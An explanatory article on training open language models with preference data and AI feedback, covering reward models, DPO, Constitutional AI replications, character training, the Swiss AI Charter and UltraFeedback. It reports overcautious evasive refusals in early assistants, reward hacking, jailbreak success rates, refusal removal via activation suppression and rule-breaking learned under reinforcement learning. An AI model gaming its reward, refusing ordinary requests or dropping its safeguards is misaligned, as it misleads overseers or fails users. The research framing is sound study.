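# Open language models trained with AI feedback: methods and the evidence on helpfulness and safety

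## How an open model is trained on preferences

An open language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people encounter these models as chat assistants, and much of what makes them assistants comes from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". People marked the pairs for the first assistants of this kind, but many developers of open models now use another language model to do it. The labels, scores or critiques it produces are called AI feedback. Experiments on how helpful and safe the resulting assistants are can be hard to interpret without knowing how training uses each pair.

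### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model's parameters, or weights, are available for download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and code that can run the model on any input. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples.

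The Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI are fully open. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of training and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points. Checkpoints let outside safety researchers test the same model before and after preference training and trace a change in behaviour to one stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes such comparisons with checkpoints from Olmo and Apertus, another fully open family. For most open-weight models, only the final version is available to test. Some releases fall in between. Tülu 3, also from the Allen Institute, comes with all the data and code for its assistant training, but it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which is only open-weight.

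### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. This does not make it an assistant because, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since web pages often contain lists of them.

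Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant in three steps that later recipes still resemble. First, they hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

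Some recent open recipes keep the same order of stages but change what goes into them. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then preference training on 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Olmo 3 follows the same sequence. Other recipes vary it. Apertus 1.5, for example, puts reinforcement learning before preference training and adds a final alignment stage. These stages take much less computing than training the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of training for the base model and about 9 for everything after it.

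Preference training does not work well on a base model. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at the company Hugging Face showed this in *Zephyr* (2023), using a model with 7 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a test on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the model scored 4.76 with preference training alone, 6.64 with SFT alone, and 7.00 with SFT followed by preference training. When they instead followed SFT with a second round of SFT on only the best-rated answers from the preference data, the score fell to 6.19. So the rejected answers seem to contain information that the model doesn't get from imitating good answers. The gain from 6.64 to 7.00 is modest, though, and on a second test, AlpacaEval, the corresponding gain was within the margin of error.

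### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Preference data are usually meant to make a model helpful and harmless, and the standard definitions of both qualities come from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can, and asks for any details it needs. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. They added that what counts as harmful varies between people, cultures and situations.

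Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which became the rejected one. The core dataset holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so "harmless" in this dataset means only that a crowdworker found a reply less harmful than the alternative.

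Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and one answer gives working instructions while the other declines. A labeller judging only helpfulness should choose the instructions, because they do what the user asked, while a labeller judging harmlessness should choose the refusal. Askell and colleagues avoid this conflict in their definition of helpfulness, which applies only "as long as this isn't harmful". But that condition is lost when separate people label separate datasets for the two qualities. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Reward models trained on a mixture could judge both, and larger ones did better.

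The conflict also affects responses to harmless requests. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy to any user who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had overemphasized harmlessness, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already earns a very good harmlessness score. Their data made this worse because workers had only marked the more harmful reply, so past the first turn of a conversation the model never saw a thoughtful response to a harmful request. A preference pair records which answer was preferred but not why, and none of the training objectives below can recover the reason.

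### Turning pairs into a score

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the final layer, and they train it by minimising this loss, given here in the notation of chosen and rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

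Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $D$ the set of preference pairs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs, $r(x,y)$ is the score, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, which is useful below.

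The score predicts human preferences only roughly, even when people supply the labels. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's helpfulness reward model on held-out comparisons, and it picked the answer that annotators preferred 63% of the time. The figure was 81% where annotators had called the preferred answer "significantly better" and about 55% where they had seen almost no difference. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers in only about 63% of cases.

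### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

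Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. Developers typically optimise the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model.

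The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. When the assistant's answers differ too much from these, it can find text that scores highly but that people dislike, which researchers call reward hacking. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant with one reward model and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. It is less clear how much the penalty contributes. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped it, while Touvron and colleagues used 0.005 to 0.01 and found that it stabilised training and reduced reward hacking.

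### Direct preference optimization

This pipeline runs several large models at once and samples new text throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. DPO is now the usual choice for open models.

The derivation starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that best satisfies the penalised objective has the form

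$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, it is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

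$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model before this training began. The logarithm of the fraction, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as the reward.

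For one example pair, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, both log-ratios start at 0 because the model and its reference are identical. The implied probability that the chosen answer wins is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the log-ratio might be +2 for the chosen answer, which is then about seven times as probable as at the start, and −3 for the rejected answer, which is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5.

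| State of the model | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Implied probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After some steps | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Both answers less probable | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so, as the bottom row shows, it falls just as far when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. DPO trains the model to rank the answers, which does not guarantee that it will produce the preferred one more often. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the log-ratios +2 and −3 would already imply a probability of 0.92 and leave little to correct. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its reference. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks more wrongly,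 and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word pieces), so long answers can produce large log-ratios merely because they are long. Lambert and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the answer's length, which should also offset the bias toward long answers in both human and model labels. This variant of DPO worked best in their comparison. They preferred it to PPO during development for its simplicity and speed, so DPO is popular in open recipes partly because of limited budgets.

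### Why open developers turned to AI labels

Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight assistant of 2023, shows how much work it took to train a model on human preferences. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 SFT annotations, partly because the fine-tuned model's answers had become about as good as those the annotators wrote. They focused instead on collecting comparisons and gathered 1,418,091. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Meta collected the labels in weekly batches because a reward model loses accuracy as the assistant changes and must be updated with comparisons of the latest version's answers. It trained five successive versions of the assistant this way. Meta released the assistant's weights but not the reward models, which were expensive to produce, so other groups could not simply reuse them.

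Few developers of open models could repeat this, but AI labels offered an alternative. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that one label costs 6 cents from a language model and 67 cents from a person, excluding the costs of training annotators and setting up the model. At those rates, 1.4 million comparisons would cost roughly $85,000 with AI labels and $950,000 with human labels. The human figure is probably too low, since Meta's dialogues were longer than the texts used for the estimate. The process also became faster. Tunstall and colleagues used no human annotation and reported typical training runs of two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. Their labels came from *UltraFeedback* (2023), a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. Anthropic had already used AI labels for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model judges answers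 by written principles. Training on AI labels is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term people also apply loosely to DPO on AI labels.

Developers have since used AI feedback on a larger scale. GPT-4o rated the answers used to build Tülu 3's preference pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data consist of 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge, another 125,000 built with a heuristic, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

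The formulas above stay the same when a model replaces the human labeller, which is convenient but also risky. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the switch as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Training then reproduces the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, and a larger dataset does not average out an error that the judge makes every time. The early open models also had a more basic safety gap. Tunstall and colleagues aimed only at helpfulness and did not address harmful outputs, noting that synthetic safety data are harder to curate. Some of the sample answers they published comply with plainly harmful requests, including one for a scam text message.

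## Self-critique guided by written principles

Constitutional AI produces safety data without asking people which answers are harmful. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, the "constitution". A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 with a closed model of 52 billion parameters. Others have since tried the self-critique on open models about a sixth of that size, with mixed results.

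### Critique and revision

*Constitutional AI* starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests. The researchers give it a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then add an instruction to the conversation, telling the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They then tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises the user against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

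A revised answer has the same format as the original, so the model can criticise and revise it again. Anthropic did this four times per prompt, each time picking one of 16 principles at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many are general and overlap, while others target particular kinds of harm. The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so Anthropic added worked examples of both to the prompt (few-shot prompting).

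The researchers ran the process on 182,831 harmful prompts, 42,496 written by crowdworkers and the rest generated by a language model. They then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the critiques, so that it would learn to give the better answer straight away. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on the original assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

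The first revision usually removed most of the harm. A reward model trained on human judgements of harmlessness gave higher scores after each further revision, while one trained on judgements of helpfulness gave lower scores. Using more principles didn't noticeably raise the harmlessness scores. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, large models did almost as well, but small models did worse. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

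### AI comparisons for harmlessness

The fine-tuned model then goes through preference training. It writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model, usually a base model, chooses between them in a multiple-choice question. The question includes one of 16 principles for comparing answers. Under one of them, the better answer is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers use the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option as the label.

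If $p$ is the probability assigned to the first answer, the reward model's loss on that pair becomes

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary reward-model loss, which keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ between the scores grows. For any lower $p$, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means a gap of about 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and 0.41 for a label of 0.6. Anthropic got much better results from these soft labels than from rounding them to 0 or 1, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

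The researchers also let the feedback model reason step by step before it chose. This helped large models judge test comparisons better, but it also made them almost certain of every choice, so the researchers limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

The method replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's labels, but it still needed a lot of human feedback on helpfulness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 model-labelled comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The assistant that wrote the first answers and revisions had also been trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

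In conversations with crowdworkers, the final assistant was more harmless than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained only on revisions had been less harmless than that human-feedback assistant, so the preference stage made a difference. The final assistant also almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison somewhat favoured it, however, because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer answers that explained their objections, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or told people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

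### A replication with Mistral 7B

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a replication with Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. The team used Mistral's own assistant version to write the answers, critiques and revisions, because it followed instructions well and had few guardrails. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, and the principles also came from Anthropic. With the principles alone, revisions could open with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which a model trained on them might copy, so the team added worked examples. It had to generate new ones because Anthropic had written its examples for a very different model.

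The preference data were simpler to make than Anthropic's. The team labeled the revision as the chosen answer and the first answer as the rejected one, so no model had to compare them. The label is wrong whenever the revision is no better than the original, which can happen if the critique misses the problem, as the team found in some cases. Both answers came from Mistral's assistant, so the data were off-policy for the model being trained.

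The team split the roughly 42,600 examples evenly between SFT and preference training. It fine-tuned the Mistral base model on the revisions and UltraChat, a large set of helpful conversations, and then applied DPO. Adding 15% of the Constitutional AI dataset to the full UltraChat set raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and adding more raised it further. The team therefore saw no sign of an alignment tax (a loss of helpfulness caused by safety training). It suspected the gain came from the strength of the Mistral assistant that wrote the revisions. After DPO, scores varied more but did not clearly drop.

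The team tested safety with ten held-out harmful prompts from the same dataset. It ran each prompt alone, with a safety instruction, with a well-known jailbreak, and with both. The table shows how many of the ten answers in each case avoided undesirable content.

| Model | Plain prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
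| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the revisions seem to have helped. DPO added no further improvement, even under the jailbreak, where there was plenty of room for it. In Anthropic's experiment, the preference stage had helped a great deal. The difference may be that Anthropic's comparisons gave the model new information about its own answers, while Hugging Face's pairs mostly repeated what the model had already learned from the SFT data, which was to prefer the revision.

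### Whether small models can teach themselves

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, got less encouraging results from Llama 3-8B. Zhang first turned the base model into a simple assistant with Alpaca-GPT4, a public instruction dataset, and had it criticise and revise its answers to harmful prompts. Zhang used about 10,000 of the resulting conversations for SFT. The new model then answered each prompt twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, giving about 5,000 pairs for DPO. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 71% to 42%.

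The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, or a little under 10%. Most of the loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. Zhang attributes the loss to the model refusing toxic questions. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics.

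A better explanation may be another fault that Zhang observed. The trained model sometimes ended an answer by repeating a polite goodbye over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse, the degeneration of a model trained on model-generated text. The model had learned to repeat itself from the revisions used for SFT, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. Zhang concludes that small models write too poorly to improve themselves and that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models.

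Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique step alone, without training the models. They took four assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters and removed their refusals by suppressing a single direction in their internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The two models based on Llama improved the most. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful revisions in several categories.

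Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved much less. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The ordinary Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but only added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

These failures don't match the models' general ability. The reasoning model scored lowest of the four on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 55.7%, compared with 70.6% for Qwen and 71.2% for Gemma. It also did worse than Qwen on most multiple-choice questions about safety. So Qwen could often pick out harmful behaviour from a list of options and still miss it in its own writing. Removing its refusals may be part of the cause. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgements fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it now almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. An unmodified Qwen might be a better critic,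 but it would also refuse more of the prompts.

The evidence for Zhang's explanation is mixed. *Constitutional AI* gives it some support, since larger models were better at picking the more harmless of two answers. But it also found that critiques improved revisions most in small models, so small models' critiques were of some use. Hugging Face used a model about the same size as Zhang's and saw no loss of helpfulness. Its critic was a more polished assistant, and its worked examples kept some of the clutter out of the revisions. The collapse in Zhang's model came from clutter that a filter could have removed, as Zhang also suggests.

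The quality of the critic and the cleaning of its revisions therefore seem to matter more than model size alone, at least around 8 billion parameters. This conclusion is tentative because the three studies also differ in almost everything else. A proper test would apply one recipe to several sizes of the same open model.

### Open Character Training

Principles can also shape how an assistant behaves in general. Hugging Face tried this on a small scale by rewriting two principles to ask for humour, which produced data full of sarcastic refusals. AI companies go further and train their assistants to have a consistent personality and values, which they call character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B 11 different characters each, including a humorous one, a loving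 one, one devoted to human flourishing, and a deliberately malicious one.

The training has three stages:

1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. **Distillation.** A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. These become the chosen answers. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers become the rejected ones. DPO then trains it on the pairs.
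3. **Introspection.** The model writes about itself and talks to itself in character. Ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, each produce 1,000 texts, and another 2,000 texts come from the conversations. The model then goes through SFT on all 12,000.

In the introspection stage, a small model learns from its own writing, and this seems to work. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the character from the response. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only with distillation, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models that also went through introspection. The researchers found that the conversations, which were more varied than the biographies, made model collapse less severe. This is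 more evidence that small models can learn from their own text, although here a stronger model had taught them first.

The characters were also fairly stable. When the researchers told models to drop any role-play and respond as their real selves, the trained models stayed in character more reliably on average than models given only a system prompt or models whose internal activations had been steered towards the character. GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained models' answers more coherent than those of the prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. But GLM 4.5 Air had written the chosen answers for training, so it may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues note the risk of circularity in using models as judges.

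They report that, apart from the malicious character, training had little effect on general ability. Their results mostly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% with either the loving or the flourishing character.

These tests show that a model stays in character, but they don't measure harmlessness, and the same method also worked for the malicious character. A stable character makes a model safer only if the constitution describes safe behaviour and the model applies it to harmful requests.

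Later work suggests that results depend heavily on the model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compared constitutions on four newer models and found that declarative wording worked best on all of them. With the best constitution, Gemma-4-31B outperformed a teacher that had the same constitution in its prompt on the main tests, and Gemma-4-12B came close. Qwen3.5-9B improved much less, and on one of the main tests no constitution raised its score much. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that character training at best made a model slower to learn to break its rules when later reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so.

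### The Swiss AI Charter

All these methods require someone to choose the principles. Anthropic's researchers said they had picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should develop future ones. Existing law is one alternative. In *Statutory AI* (2026), the model criticises and revises its answers using penal code articles that the researchers selected for each category of harm. The researchers didn't have to invent principles, but the method can't be applied to a prompt that belongs to no category.

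*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swiss AI Charter, which the developers wrote for the fully open Swiss model of the same name. Its 11 articles are based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and cover matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. The lowest figure was 93%, for an article about not giving licensed professional advice. But people find it easy to agree with broad principles one at a time, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would want when two articles conflict.

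Apertus uses its charter to guide a judge model, and only on controversial topics. It does not critique or revise its own answers. The team used another open model, Qwen3-32B, to sort prompts by whether the answer depends on a person's ideology. Its labels matched human labels 73% of the time, while any two people agreed 66% of the time. A standard reward model scored answers to the 380,537 uncontroversial prompts. For the 72,698 controversial ones, Qwen3-32B was given the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9, then compared the five best answers in pairs. The answers came from five other open models and from Apertus itself.

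The team then trained Apertus on these scores with a method called quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right], \qquad Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

$q(x,y)$ is the share of ten reference answers, all written by Apertus before this stage, that score no higher than answer $y$. The other symbols have the same meaning as in DPO. DPO needs pairs of answers to cancel $Z(x)$, but ranks are evenly distributed for every prompt, so here $Z$ can be calculated from $\beta$ alone. Each answer then gets its own target probability, and the model can't reduce the loss by making both answers in a pair less likely, as it can with DPO. The team divided $\beta$ by the length of the answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, only answers that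 rank above roughly 90% of the references have a target higher than their starting probability. QRPO performed about as well as DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus and better on the 70-billion-parameter one.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the larger Apertus gave harmful answers to 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of requests that used human-written jailbreaks. These figures reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much the charter contributed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to work on resistance to jailbreaks. They argue that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with further training, so whoever deploys the model has to add protection around it.

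## Preference labels from a stronger model

Most early open assistants trained on AI feedback used GPT-4's preferences rather than self-critique. Developers collected answers from many models, had GPT-4 grade or rank them, and trained a smaller model to prefer the highest-rated answers. Zephyr-7B and Starling-7B, both released in 2023, are the best-known examples. Both did very well on tests of helpfulness, but GPT-4's labels make a model safer only if they penalise harmful answers.

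### UltraFeedback

The 63,967 prompts in *UltraFeedback* come from six public datasets. About 20,000 come from ChatGPT conversations that people shared online, and another 20,000 come from two collections of model-written instructions. The rest are standard language tasks and questions that test whether a model repeats falsehoods.

For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to weak research models such as Pythia-12B. The pool included several sizes of the same model, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat. Different sizes of a model give answers that are similar in style but differ in quality, so a model trained on the grades is less likely to learn to reward style instead of quality. The team also gave each model an extra instruction, such as to admit uncertainty, to make the answers vary more.

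GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness (getting the facts right), honesty (acknowledging gaps in the model's knowledge) and helpfulness. It graded all four answers to a prompt together, using a description of each grade, and had to explain its grades. For instruction-following, a 1 meant the answer was irrelevant to the request and a 5 meant it met every requirement. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

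The detailed grades seem to be slightly better training data than the overall scores. The team trained one reward model on each, mixed with the same human-labelled data, and tested both on four sets of human preferences. The models were about equally accurate on three sets, but on the fourth, the model trained on detailed grades was 65.2% accurate and the other 62.0%. This may be because GPT-4 saw the answers side by side only when it gave the detailed grades.

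The team also asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. On average, the students agreed with GPT-4 in 59.7% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Chance agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks, where it called fewer ties than the students and more often judged that the team's own model had lost. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the students' judgements.

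GPT-4 also seems to rate detailed answers higher. In one published example, a question about when to take vitamin D supplements, GPT-4 gave its own short answer a 4 for instruction-following because the answer could have been more detailed, and gave a 5 to longer answers from two weaker models.

### Harmful requests under the four criteria

Harmlessness is not one of the four criteria. Suppose a user asks for a scam text message, and one model writes it while another politely declines. The grades below are invented but follow the criteria.

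| Criterion | Writes the scam message | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 1 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Honesty | 3 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.25 |

The scam message has the higher average, so it becomes the chosen answer, and preference training makes the model more likely to write it than to refuse. This doesn't depend much on the exact grades. A refusal with full marks for truthfulness and honesty but the lowest grade for instruction-following and helpfulness averages 3. An answer with full marks for instruction-following and helpfulness averages more than 3 unless it gets a 1 for both truthfulness and honesty, in which case the two tie.

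GPT-4 may not apply the criteria so literally. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, so it might give a scam message a low score regardless of the rating instructions. But the UltraFeedback team did not deliberately include conversations about safety, and it warned that models trained on the data could still behave unethically if users provoked them. If the dataset contains few harmful prompts, its main effect on safety may be indirect, because most pairs would teach the model to prefer the answer that does more of what the user asked and few would teach it when to refuse.

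### Zephyr-7B

Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's grades to build preference pairs. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and they picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always using the worst answer, to make the pairs more varied and the task harder. As a result, some pairs are nearly tied. If four answers average 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5, there is a one-in-three chance that the two answers in the pair differ by only 0.25, which could easily be noise in GPT-4's grading.

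Later work supports this concern. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the rewards that a Mistral model implicitly gave to the two answers in each UltraFeedback pair, and found that the difference was close to zero for most pairs. Their method requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the other's by a margin, which is smaller when the model's rewards are close, so doubtful labels have less influence. They also replaced the original answers with the best and worst of five that the model in training wrote for each prompt, as picked by a separate reward model. The adjustable margin improved results on chat benchmarks by 4.4% on average.

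Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral 7B. For SFT, Tunstall and colleagues used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. A model trained on all of them made capitalization mistakes and began even simple answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out answers containing such phrases, which left about 200,000 conversations. The filter may also have removed some refusals, since these often begin similarly.

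The final model was trained for one pass over the SFT data and three over the preference pairs. DPO used batches of 32 pairs and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one fortieth of the rate for SFT. After one pass over the pairs, the model ranked them almost perfectly, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but two more passes still improved its MT-Bench score.

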